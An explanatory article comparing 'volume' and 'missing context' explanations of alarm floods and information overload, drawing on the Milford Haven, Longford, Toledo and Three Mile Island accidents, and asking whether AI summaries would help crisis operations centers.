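# Information overload and alarm floods in crisis operations centers

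## What alarm floods and information overload are

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms reach a control room operator faster than the operator can handle them. Information overload is the broader condition in which people receive more information than they can use in the time they have, and their decisions suffer as a result. Engineers have worked on alarm floods since the early 1990s, mainly in refineries, chemical plants and power stations. Management researchers have written about information overload for longer, often focusing on auditors, managers and shoppers.

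Both literatures bear on whether AI-written analysis helps when a crisis produces more messages than people can use. An AI system can summarize a hundred field reports in the time a duty officer takes to read a few, but it can also add a hundred pages to that officer's reading. According to a 1990s paper on emergency response published by the National Academies, technology adds no value if it only gives more information to a decision-maker who already has too much. Whether an AI system would only add to the overload depends on why people make mistakes when they have too many messages, and there are two rival explanations.

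### Alarms and the operators who answer them

An alarm signals a condition that needs a timely response from an operator, usually with a sound and either a flashing light or a line on a screen. *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), from the International Society of Automation (ISA), quotes the American standard, which limits alarms to equipment malfunctions, process deviations and other abnormal conditions "requiring a timely response". A light that shows a pump running normally is not an alarm. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also says that every alarm should have a defined response and that the operator should have enough time to carry it out before the condition escalates.

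The alarm consultant Hollifield points out in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* that an engineer can switch on about a dozen kinds of alarm for one temperature sensor by ticking boxes. Most installed systems end up mixing true alarms with routine status messages.

To answer an alarm, the operator has to notice it, understand what is causing it, decide what to do, act, and then check whether the action worked. Understanding the cause can be the slow part. In Hollifield's example, the level is too high in a tank with three inlet streams and three outlet streams. One, two or all three inlets may be flowing too fast, which gives seven possible causes. One, two or all three outlets may be flowing too slowly, which gives seven more, and combinations of inlet and outlet problems give another 49. The operator has to compare the trend in each flow with its proper value, and might get through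 only a few such alarms in an hour. An alarm for a stopped pump is much easier, because the operator only has to restart the pump or, if it won't restart, start the spare.

Several alarms can also share one cause. HSE's *Warning signs* describes flooding as a knock-on effect, in which an alarm in one system sets off a great many others in related systems. *OperAItor*, a November 2026 paper, gives the same warning about AI agents that run a simulated chemical process. The plant has 22 configured alarms, and a single equipment fault can set off several at once. An agent that treats each alarm as a separate problem is therefore working on the wrong thing, and acknowledging an alarm does not change the state of the plant.

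### Emergency operations centers

An emergency operations center is a room away from the scene of a disaster where several agencies gather reports and coordinate resources. Some centers now work partly or wholly online. According to the *NIMS Emergency Operations Center How-to Quick Reference Guide* (2022) from FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, a center collects a large amount of data from many sources during an incident, and analysts from the organizations involved condense it into reports for decision-makers. No two centers have quite the same design. Some direct the response on the ground, while others only find and send resources.

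The people in a crisis operations center may not normally work together. Militello, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *Information flow during crisis management*, observed two county-level exercises and described the teams as ad hoc. A county center brings together local government, fire, police, hospitals, utilities and the Red Cross. Together they have to get supplies to first responders, arrange transport for casualties, track deaths and set up shelters.

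In a plant, an engineer has chosen each alarm in advance, along with the threshold that triggers it and, if the plant follows HSE's principles, the response to it. An emergency operations center has no such list. Its reports arrive largely as prose from agencies with different vocabularies and concerns, and few have a predefined response. If the police report that a road bridge has closed, for example, ambulances might need new routes, a shelter might need a different site, or nothing might need to change if the hospital on the far side has already moved its patients. Somebody has to work out which of these applies, and the answer may be in another agency's report.

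### When a flood begins and ends

By convention, an alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms reach one operator within ten minutes, and it ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives both figures. Without the gap between them, a rate that hovered around ten would count as a string of short floods.

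Three documents support the convention. EEMUA 191 is a guide that an association of industrial equipment users first issued in 1999; the current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is the American standard, published in 2009 and revised in 2016. The international standard, IEC 62682, adapts ISA-18.2 and first appeared in 2014; its second edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

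Ten alarms in ten minutes is well above a comfortable load. The IChemE Safety Centre sets a target of about one per ten minutes for normal operation, reasoning that an operator takes ten minutes on average to evaluate a situation, correct it and see the process start to recover. An ISA blog post says an operator can manage at most about 12 alarms an hour, and that more than 30 is very likely too demanding. It notes that not everyone agrees with these numbers, and that they depend on the type of process and the difficulty of the response. Hollifield thinks an operator might keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes for a short while if the alarms are simple.

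Between roughly two and ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator may be falling behind even though no flood has begun under the convention. Because the convention measures only the plant's alarm output, it is useful for counting floods but a poor measure of whether the operator is coping.

Averages also hide floods. Hollifield describes a week with an average of 138 alarms a day, or 0.96 every ten minutes, which looks excellent but could include floods of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and 134 in 30 minutes. An operator who handled ten alarms every ten minutes would get through 40 in the first flood and 30 in the second, and would probably miss the other 78 and 104, or 182 in all. Hollifield calls this method simplistic. It probably also underestimates the number of missed alarms, because it assumes a pace that Hollifield doubts anyone can sustain.

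### How a backlog grows

The calculation above treats every alarm over the limit as lost, but some would wait, and an emergency operations center can keep its unread reports. These waiting items are the backlog. If *a* items arrive per minute and people handle *h* per minute, the backlog grows by *a* − *h* per minute when *a* is greater than *h*. When *a* falls below *h*, the backlog shrinks by *h* − *a* per minute until it is gone.

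In a hypothetical emergency operations center, one officer can read and pass on one report a minute. On a calm day a report arrives every two minutes, so the officer is idle half the time. Then a dam fails, and for 30 minutes reports arrive at four a minute. The backlog grows by three a minute and reaches 90. When arrivals return to one every two minutes, the officer can reduce the backlog by only half a report a minute. Clearing it takes another three hours, even though reports are arriving at the normal rate.

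If the officer reads reports in order of arrival, one that comes in at the end of the burst waits 90 minutes, and by then the water from the dam has already arrived downstream. The officer could instead practice triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and importance before anyone acts on them. If the sorting is right, urgent reports are handled sooner, but sorting takes time and may lead to a miss, an important item that the officer passes over.

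Small changes in the two rates have large effects on recovery, as three versions of the case show.

| Version of the case | Backlog when the burst ends | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| One officer; five reports per ten minutes after the burst | 90 | 3 hours |
| Two officers; five reports per ten minutes after the burst | 60 | 40 minutes |
| One officer; nine reports per ten minutes after the burst | 90 | 15 hours |

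Spare capacity, the difference between *h* and *a*, matters most after the burst. An AI system that handles reports by itself raises *h*. One whose output people must read raises *a*, unless they can safely read that output instead of the original reports. The same product may well do both, in which case its net effect has to be measured.

This arithmetic is simplified because it holds *h* constant. People hurry, tire, skip items and forget them, and research on information overload is largely about how their handling changes as the load rises.

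### Information overload

*A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (Eppler and Mengis, 2003) is a standard review of that research, based on 97 articles from accounting, marketing, organization science and information systems. Under what Eppler and Mengis call the classic definition, which goes back to work by Galbraith in 1974, overload occurs when a task requires someone to process more information in the available time than they can. This is close to the condition *a* > *h*, but researchers also care about the quality of the resulting decisions, which a backlog of unimportant items need not harm.

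Eppler and Mengis report that, across several disciplines, people decide better as they receive more information, but only up to a point. Beyond that point their performance falls rapidly, and they get confused, set priorities badly and find it harder to recall what they read earlier. Scholars have disputed this inverted-U curve, though Eppler and Mengis regard it as confirmed. They also cite evidence that a fairly high load can raise a person's capacity for a while, so *h* may move in either direction.

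Other definitions in the review put less weight on quantity. Some also consider how new, ambiguous, uncertain or complex the information is, so three reports that contradict each other could burden an officer more than 30 routine ones. Others define overload by feelings of stress, confusion or anxiety, identified through interviews and surveys. That seems a weak guide in an emergency, where an officer may feel calm because they haven't yet read the one alarming report.

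Alarm floods and information overload can occur separately. Fifteen alarms in ten minutes are a flood even if an experienced operator sees at once that a single tripped compressor caused them all. A few ambiguous reports can overload the people who must act on them within minutes, even though there are far too few to count as a flood.

### Two explanations

According to the volume explanation, judgment fails because too many messages arrive. People can read and think only so fast, and when messages arrive faster than that, they miss important ones, even if each one is clear.

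According to the context explanation, judgment fails because operators cannot tell from the messages what they mean together, regardless of how many there are. An operator may read every message and still not know what is happening.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload*, a study for the US Air Force, sort earlier proposals by the diagnosis behind them. Designers who see clutter put less data on the screen. Those who see a workload bottleneck, with too much to examine in the time available, automate part of the work. Both diagnoses attribute overload to volume. Woods and colleagues prefer to describe the problem as finding what is significant when nobody knows beforehand which data will be informative, and their remedy is to organize the data so that its relationships become visible.

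They illustrate this with a message that valve X is closed. On its own, the message reports only the valve's position. If the operator knows that the valve should be open in the current mode of operation, it means that the valve is in the wrong position. If the valve is on the path currently supplying a reservoir, it means that the supply is disturbed, and how much that matters depends on whether another path is available. The text of the message is the same in each case. Removing other messages from the screen would not help the operator work out which meaning applies, and might remove the one needed to do so.

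Slaugenhaupt writes in *From managing to optimizing alarms*, an article in ISA's magazine, that most discussion in the alarm profession is about reducing the number of alarms, but that effective alarms depend on making the right choices rather than reaching a specific number.

An AI system should respond differently depending on whether the problem is volume or missing context. If the problem is volume, the system should sort, merge and withhold reports, and every extra paragraph it writes adds to the load. If the problem is missing context, a page that correctly connects 30 scattered reports could be worth the time it takes to read, even though it is one more document. Accident records offer some help in choosing between these explanations because the cases differ. Staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion, which fits the volume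 explanation. One operator at Three Mile Island in 1979 complained that the alarm panel gave no useful information, which is closer to the context explanation. Neither fact is enough to establish the cause of the accident, since a long barrage can also be hard to interpret and an uninformative panel can also show too many alarms.

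## Milford Haven and the case that volume is the problem

Alarm engineers argue that too many alarms leave operators too little time. When alarms arrive faster than an operator can work through them, the operator has to skip a step, most likely diagnosis, which can be the slowest. Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015), in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, treat keeping an alarm in view while others arrive as a separate step, because in an overload later alarms can bury an important one. According to *Alarm floods and plant incidents*, a Digital Refining article from the alarm-management vendor ProSys, acknowledging alarms can become the operator's only response in a bad flood. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, states in its briefing note *Alarm handling* (2011) that operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute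 in an emergency will soon abandon the alarm list and try to solve the problem without it.

Too many alarms on ordinary days also do harm. According to *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a process safety reference work quoted in the Energy Institute's note, when too many alarms stay active for too long, operators come to disregard many of them and may even disable the devices that produce them. Operators have therefore learned that most alarms don't matter before a real flood arrives.

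### The explosion at the Texaco refinery

On the morning of Sunday, July 24, 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire that forced the crude distillation unit to shut down. During the morning, every unit of the Pembroke Cracking Company, which the refinery supplied, also shut down except the one that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the attempts to keep that unit running among the failures behind the accident.

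The outlet valve on one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbon into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system and the flare line, which carries waste gas away to burn. The knock-out drum on that line, which catches liquid before it reaches the flare, overfilled, and its outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped, ignited about 110 meters away and exploded, about five hours after the storm first upset the plant. The last fires went out on Tuesday evening. Repairs cost about £48 million, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a page by a former HSE inspector.

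For several hours after the lightning strike, the two operators received alarms at an estimated rate of more than one every two or three seconds. HSE's investigators could count the alarms exactly only for the last 10.7 minutes, when the one surviving alarm record showed 275. The plant had about 2,040 configured alarms, and 87% of them were high priority, including many that were merely informative. The operators were canceling alarms without reading them. About 25 minutes before the explosion, an alarm went off for the flare drum, but nobody is known to have seen it. *Improved Process Performance Using "Best Practices" in Alarm Management* (Hewitt and Andow, 2009) quotes the investigators' finding that warnings of the developing problem "were lost in the plethora of instrument alarms".

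### Seconds per alarm

The 275 alarms arrived over 10.7 minutes, an average of one every 2.3 seconds. If the two operators had divided them evenly, with neither looking at the other's share, each would have had 4.7 seconds per alarm. The limit that the profession later adopted, ten alarms in ten minutes, gives one operator 60 seconds per alarm. Even with the alarms evenly divided, each operator would have received them at about 13 times the rate at which a flood begins. If both operators had to look at every alarm, the rate was nearly 26 times that threshold.

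At one alarm every 2.3 seconds, about 640 alarms would have arrived in the last 25 minutes, and operators would have had to find the flare-drum alarm among them. If the priorities of these alarms matched those of the configured alarms, about 560 were high priority, so sorting by priority would barely have shortened the search. At the rate where a flood begins, two operators would have had at most 50 alarms to read in that time. This is very good evidence that volume was the problem, because an alarm on the drum that failed had reached the control room early enough for operators to act.

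HSE recommended that operators be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, that a plant have no more alarms than an operator can monitor, and that its ultimate safety not depend on anyone responding to an alarm. HSE then published a study, based on visits to 15 chemical and power plants and a survey of 96 control room operators, that concluded the Texaco problems were widespread and preventable. Metzger, in *ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2*, traces the performance targets in EEMUA 191, the 1999 guide, to the same research. The industry wondered whether such aggressive targets were realistic, but later research on operators' workload supported them.

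### The remedy, step by step

EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2 share a central method called alarm rationalization. A company first writes an alarm philosophy, a document that sets out what counts as an alarm and who is responsible for the system. A team from several disciplines, including operators, then reviews the alarms.

For each alarm, the team writes down what the operator is supposed to do, and takes the alarm off the list if nobody can name a response. The control system can still record the event. A high level in a flare drum stays on the list because the operator can cut off whatever is filling the drum.

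Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre allows an existing plant to begin with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly. Some of these chatter, switching on and off because a measurement is hovering around the threshold. Engineers can add a short delay, or a deadband, which keeps the alarm on until the measurement has moved well clear of the threshold. Either change reduces the number of alarms without removing a warning. Frequent chattering can also indicate faulty hardware that needs repair.

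Next the team sets each alarm's priority, based on what would happen if the operator missed it and how long the operator has to act. A tank that will overflow in five minutes should outrank an identical tank that will take an hour. The usual target is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. On that split, the unit at Milford Haven would have had about 100 high-priority alarms instead of nearly 1,800.

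Getting the priorities right also makes closer checks practical. Hunter and colleagues designed a review in which an analyst tests each critical alarm against 35 statements drawn from EEMUA 191, which takes around 15 minutes per alarm. Reviewing 100 alarms would take about 25 hours, compared with 450 hours for 1,800.

Even a well-chosen set of alarms can flood an operator when the plant changes state. Engineers typically set thresholds for normal running, so a useful low-flow alarm becomes meaningless once somebody stops the flow on purpose. Under state-based suppression, engineers define states such as running, starting up and shut down, and decide which alarms matter in each. The control system detects the current state and silences the alarms that don't matter in it. If a compressor trips, for example, pressure and flow downstream will fall, so the system suppresses those alarms and shows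 the trip, along with anything abnormal for a stopped compressor, such as a rising level upstream. If the system misidentifies the state, it can hide an alarm that matters.

Finally, the company measures the result. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests replaying the past month's or year's alarms with the proposed changes applied, to estimate their effect before anyone alters the live system. Its targets for upsets include no more than ten alarms in the worst ten minutes and less than 1% of the time in flood. The second target is surprisingly lenient. One percent of a year is almost 88 hours, so a plant could have a five-hour flood like Milford Haven's every month and still meet it, and only the limit on the worst ten minutes would reveal the problem.

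### One plant before and after

The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant from HSE's 1998 research that averaged one alarm a minute. Nine alarms accounted for 85% of all alarm activity. One of them went off 921 times in seven days, or about once every 11 minutes, which is nearly the recommended maximum for an operator's whole console. Another 30 alarms were permanently on. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed a further 15%. The average alarm rate fell by 26%, and the number of permanently active alarms fell to eight.

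One alarm a minute is 10,080 a week, of which the nine worst would have produced about 8,570. After the changes, the total was about 7,460 a week, or 7.4 every ten minutes, still more than seven times the recommended average. If the company had silenced the nine alarms completely and done nothing else, the rate would have dropped to about 1.5 every ten minutes. So the nine must still have produced at least 5,900 alarms a week, assuming that the other alarms did not become more frequent. The Energy Institute does not explain why. Some of the nine may have been triggered by real faults that needed a repair crew and that reconfiguring the alarms would not fix.

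The method worked, but the plant remained far from the guideline. The example also covers only the average rate, so it isn't evidence of what would have happened in an upset.

### The industry's record

The Energy Institute's note compares EEMUA's recommendations with typical figures from four groups of plants, supplied by Matrikon, a company that sells alarm software.

| Measure | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemical | Power | Other |
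|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Average per ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Peak per ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
| Alarms permanently on | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| High-priority share | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

These figures are rough. For instance, two thousand alarms a day is about 14 every ten minutes, not 8. But rounding cannot explain gaps this large, and they are widest at the peaks, which were 18 to 35 times the recommended limit.

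Better evidence comes from a survey by the ASM Consortium, a group of companies that studies abnormal situations in plants. Hewitt and Andow report that the survey collected a total of 90 months of data from 37 operator consoles. Some sites consistently met the EEMUA target for the average alarm rate, and normal rates had fallen greatly in a few years, mostly because sites had applied the EEMUA guidance. But no console stayed under the flood limit for the whole period, and 60% had at least one ten-minute window with more than 100 alarms. The peak rate was not closely correlated with how thoroughly a site had rationalized its alarms.

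Rationalization clearly reduces the everyday alarm load, but the survey found little sign that sites which had done more of it had lower peaks in emergencies. This is awkward for the profession because the volume explanation is mainly about emergencies. Hewitt, who directed the consortium, and Andow call floods the most difficult problem and say that more work is needed. The survey does not show that rationalization is useless in a flood, since the sites also differed in their processes, automation and number of alarms.

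Alarm engineers also often cite the accident at Longford, Australia, where explosions at Esso's gas plant in September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Operators had routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day. That is an average of fewer than three every ten minutes, far below a flood, so the problem on ordinary days looks more like lost trust than lack of time. Investigators also found that the company habitually ran the plant beyond its alarm thresholds, which almost guarantees alarms that nobody intends to act on.

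The best-known figure from Longford, 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or one every five seconds, comes from Andrew Hopkins's book *Lessons from Longford*. In the passage that Human Factors 101 quotes, Hopkins says that Esso's investigators counted the alarms after an incident, but he does not say that this incident was the explosion. The figure is good evidence of how many alarms a Longford shift could bring, but not of how many the operators faced on the day of the disaster.

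The alarm count is firmer for a more recent accident, a fire on September 20, 2022, that killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. Several vessels had overfilled during a series of upsets, and naphtha, a flammable liquid, had overflowed into the fuel gas system. The brothers released the contents of a drum to the ground, and the resulting vapor cloud caught fire. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), lists alarm flood as one of four safety issues. According to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, control room operators had faced a flood of 3,712 alarms over nearly 12 hours, and the excess contributed to delays and errors in dealing with the overflow. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, gives the peak as 281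 alarms in ten minutes.

| Event | Alarms | Rate per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven, last 10.7 minutes | 275 | 257 |
| Longford, one 12-hour shift | 8,500 | 118 |
| Toledo, nearly 12 hours | 3,712 | about 52 |
| Toledo, worst ten minutes | 281 | 281 |

The rates cover everyone on duty, so the load on each person depends on how many operators shared the alarms. Even so, Toledo's worst ten minutes brought more alarms than Milford Haven's last ten, 28 years after Milford Haven and 23 years after the first EEMUA guide. Toledo only partly supports the volume explanation, however. AIHA also notes that operators had no procedure for dealing with liquid in the drum, a problem that fewer alarms would not have solved.

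The refinery's new operator, the Ohio Refining Company, has since added EEMUA guidance to its alarm philosophy. It measures floods daily and monthly, and keeps a list of consoles that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes, with a follow-up action for each. The CSB has closed its recommendation on the subject. These procedural changes are sensible, but a fall in the number of floods would be better evidence that they work.

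Other recent findings are mostly discouraging. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, audited drillers' control cabins and found high alarm rates and many permanently active alarms at several companies. Some companies lacked an adequate alarm philosophy or the tools to analyze their alarms. Havtil's earlier audits of central control rooms had found similar problems. According to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026), the ship classification society Lloyd's Register analyzed more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 working vessels. Many of the ships generated thousands of alarms a day, most of little operational value.

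### Why floods persisted

Metzger reports that the number of alarms facing an operator grew over the years from a few hundred to many hundreds or thousands. Cost is part of the reason. When control systems ran on compressed air, each new alarm meant buying hardware, but on a computer a new alarm is free and seems to add security. Incentives probably contribute too, because an engineer who leaves out an alarm may have to explain that after an accident, whereas the operator bears the burden of an unnecessary one.

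The same bias affects alarm priorities. Guy (2016), in *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, an undergraduate dissertation on alarm management at two companies, found that alarms had high priority five to six times as often as the standards allow. Guy estimated that targeted suppression could cut alarm rates by 30%, but did not measure this reduction.

A deeper reason is that rationalization mostly judges alarms one at a time. Fifty alarms may each have a sound purpose and a defined response, yet one compressor trip can still set them all off together. This would explain why the consortium's survey found that averages improved but peaks persisted. Only suppression by plant state addresses the problem directly, and it takes more effort because engineers must determine in advance which alarms will follow each change of state. In its article from about 2012,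 ProSys concluded that industry had made no progress on floods since 1999 and argued for controlling alarms through every state of the process. ProSys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the survey results point the same way.

The IChemE Safety Centre warns that alarm system performance deteriorates without continuing management, as people modify the plant and add alarms. A company that cleans up its alarms once and then disbands the team will probably need another clean-up.

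### The missing overview and the shut valve

The main objection to the volume explanation comes from the other problems that HSE's account of Milford Haven lists alongside the excessive alarms. The control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. With that valve shut, liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving by the normal outlet. A display that compared the flow in with the flow out might have made this obvious, but the operators had to work it out from separate screens, and the valve position they were shown was wrong. Even if they had received a tenth of the alarms and read every one, the control system would still have shown the outlet as open.

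Alarm specialists have two replies. One is that their discipline has always covered more than the number of alarms. ISA-18.2 calls for alarm information on the process graphics, the consortium's guidelines give more detail on how to display it, and Hewitt and Andow say that good graphics with built-in help on each alarm bring real benefits. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* says that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may require a tenfold cut in alarms, but it also discusses factors other than their number.

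The other reply is that the flare drum had its own alarm, which did not depend on the faulty valve signal. An operator who saw that alarm would have known something was wrong with the drum, whatever the screen showed about the valve, and would have had 25 minutes to act. Somebody would probably have noticed it if there had been fewer alarms.

The second reply is persuasive about those last 25 minutes but explains less about the hours before them, when the vessel was filling and nobody understood why. It also holds only if people who were trying hard to keep the unit running would have shut it down because of one more alarm. The first reply somewhat weakens the case that volume is the problem, because a display that shows how measurements relate to one another is a remedy for missing context. Hunter and colleagues, who are alarm consultants themselves, go further and argue that a site that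 measures only its alarm load may have little basis beyond assumption for believing that operators will respond reliably in a serious upset.

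## Three Mile Island and the case that missing context is the problem

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open on one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. For more than two hours, the operators let cooling water escape without realizing it. They noticed most of the readings that pointed to the stuck valve, but found a wrong explanation for each one. People often describe the accident as a case of too many alarms, and more than 100 did go off in the first few minutes. But Three Mile Island is a better test than Milford Haven of whether seeing the information is enough, because nobody at Milford Haven is known to have seen the crucial alarm.

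### How the reactor lost its water

In a reactor of this type, pumps circulate water through the hot core and then through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water called feedwater. The steam drives a turbine. The water in the core must not boil, so the plant keeps it under very high pressure. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controls the pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure rises too far. If this valve fails to shut, operators can close a backup called the block valve.

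At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., the feedwater pumps stopped. For the next 13 seconds, the reactor responded much as its designers intended. The turbine shut down, the water in the core heated up, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened. Control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6% as much heat as the reaction had, so the core needed cooling. When the pressure fell, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. Its red light on the control panel still went out, because the light responded only to the electrical signal that opens the valve, which had ended. The operators took this to mean that the valve was shut.

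Two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started emergency pumps, which began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. If the operators had left them running, the core would have stayed covered. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had learned to treat that level as a measure of how much water the whole system held. They had also been strongly warned in training against letting the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, which would make the pressure hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut one down and cut back the other. Cornell (1979), staff director of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inquiry led by Mitchell Rogovin, circulated a draft report that put the net flow at only about 25 gallons a minute for most of the first hour and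 a half.

At first the pressurizer level rose because the pumps were adding water and the water already there was expanding as it heated. After about five and a half minutes, it was rising because the pressure had dropped so far that water in the core was boiling, and the steam was pushing water out of the core and up into the pressurizer. The pressurizer was filling even though the system as a whole was losing water. The operators saw the rising level and drained off still more water.

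Another fault distracted them. The emergency feedwater pumps had started, but closed valves were blocking the pipes to the steam generators, which boiled dry in under two minutes. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed, and the operators missed the other. They found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but the problem took up their attention just as the water in the core was beginning to boil.

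Soon after 5:00, the four pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators feared damage and had shut down all four by 5:41. At 6:22, somebody closed the block valve, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. About 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the cooling system's capacity, had escaped in the first 100 minutes. The top of the core was already out of the water, and the operators didn't turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour.

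### The alarm panel and the printer

The control room had more than 750 alarms, according to Cornell's draft. Nothing distinguished the urgent ones from the minor ones, and many were hard to read from where the operators normally stood. About 100 went off in the first few minutes. Even spread over ten minutes, that would be ten times the threshold for an alarm flood under the later convention.

A horn sounded until an operator acknowledged the alarms, but once they were acknowledged, the operators would lose track of which alarms had come on and which had since cleared. So for some time they acknowledged none and worked through the noise. A congressman later asked Frederick whether there was any way to shut off the horn and the bell in order to think, and Frederick said no.

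A computer kept a printed record, with a line whenever a measurement went into alarm, another when it returned to normal, and others when major equipment started or stopped. The printer printed only one line every four seconds. At that speed, 100 alarms would take nearly seven minutes to print, and Frederick had cut the emergency water before then.

Cornell reports that the printer was at one point more than two hours behind. A two-hour delay implies a queue of about 1,800 lines. The queue probably held fewer separate alarms than that, since one alarm could produce at least two lines. An operator could bring the printer up to date only by erasing everything in the queue. Cornell concludes in the draft that the backlog, and the many unimportant alarms in it, made the computer nearly useless for diagnosis.

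Frederick had warned the company about this. In a letter to a manager, he wrote that the alarm system "contributes little in the analysis of a casualty" (an emergency at the plant) and passed on the operators' suggestions for improving it before it caused severe problems. The company had not changed the system by the day of the accident. Cornell's draft dates the letter to a year before the accident, but an endnote gives March 1979, the month of the accident. The earlier date seems more likely, because the draft also quotes an operator's letter, again from a year before the accident, about a shutdown in March 1978.

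The document containing that inconsistency was a second draft, which the staff were still sending out for comment in mid-December 1979. The final Rogovin report came out the following month. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, independently found hundreds of alarms on the panel and more than 100 sounding in the first few minutes, which supports the draft's alarm figures. The Commission's account of the causes does not cover the printer, so the printer's speed and two-hour delay should count as draft figures.

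### What the operators saw

If the volume explanation were enough, the important readings should have been lost among the alarms. Most of them were not.

| Reading | How the operators explained it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve light went out | The valve had shut | The opening signal had ended, but the valve was stuck |
| Pipe beyond the valve reached 285°F | Heat from an old leak and one brief opening | Steam and water were still escaping |
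| Drain tank was full, then read empty | The old leak and one brief opening had overfilled it | A continuous flow had burst the tank's safety disc |
| Pressurizer level rose while pressure fell | The system had too much water | The system was losing water, and the core began to boil |
| Circulating pumps shook | The pumps might break | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

The old leak contributed a lot to these mistakes. A valve on the pressurizer, probably one of the safety valves next to the relief valve, had been leaking since the fall of 1978, and the company had put off the repair until the next shutdown. The temperature in the pipe beyond the relief valve was usually about 180°F, close to its alarm point of 200°F. The leaking water collected in the drain tank, and operators had to pump it out about once a shift. After several months, a hot pipe and a full tank had become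 normal.

The operators also apparently believed that a stuck relief valve would heat the pipe to more than 500°F. But steam loses pressure and cools as it passes through such a valve, so the pipe could get no hotter than about 300°F. A reading of 285°F was close to that maximum, but it looked fairly mild to someone expecting 500°F.

The drain tank's gauges were behind the control panel, a walk of about 50 feet. One operator checked them 10 to 15 minutes into the accident and found the tank full. Soon afterwards, the shift supervisor from the other reactor checked and found it empty. The group correctly concluded that the tank's safety disc had burst, but they blamed the old leak. The gauges showed only current values. Cornell thinks a recording of the previous few minutes would probably have revealed the stuck valve, because the operators would have seen the tank filling steadily.

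The control room's most damaging gap was in how it displayed the state of the core's water. Whether water boils depends on both its temperature and its pressure. At the reactor's normal pressure, it boils at about 650°F, but at 1,000 pounds per square inch it boils at about 545°F. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island points out that the panel showed both temperature and pressure but did not directly indicate that the combination meant the water was turning to steam. The panel also had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself. The emergency procedure for a loss of cooling water described low pressure together with a low water level in the pressurizer. The operators saw low pressure and a high level, so the procedure did not seem to apply.

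These gaps are the best evidence against blaming the accident on too much information alone. A boiling indicator might have prevented the accident, even though it would have added a signal to a room that already had far too many. A light that showed the valve's actual position would have left the number of signals unchanged. According to Cornell's draft, it is reasonable to assume that with such a light, the operators would have closed the block valve well before the core was damaged.

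Missing context does not explain all of this. The valve light was misleading, and without a water gauge the operators lacked data. The context explanation fits best where the operators had accurate readings but could not see what they meant together, as with pressure and temperature, or the pipe and the tank. Cornell's draft accepts that the operators had all the information they needed to prevent the accident, but blames the control room, the training and the procedures for the operators' failure to use it.

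It also finds no sign that the operators were incompetent. The shift supervisor on duty had scored higher than any other Three Mile Island operator on the latest requalification exam, and the two control room operators were in the upper half.

### People who came fresh to the problem

The Essex Corporation, a human factors firm that studied the control room for the Rogovin inquiry, partly blamed "set", psychologists' term for the tendency to interpret new information in line with recent experience. The operators were used to a leaking valve, so they attributed the hot pipe to the leak. Essex noted that several important decisions, including the realization that the relief valve was open, came from people new to the problem.

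According to Cornell's draft, a supervisor arriving for the next shift looked at the pipe temperatures 2 hours and 18 minutes into the accident. The pipe beyond the relief valve was at 229°F, about 25°F hotter than the pipe from the safety valves. If the heat had come from a leaking safety valve, that valve's pipe should have been the hotter one. The supervisor used the same panels as everyone else and needed only two readings, but compared them in a way nobody had before.

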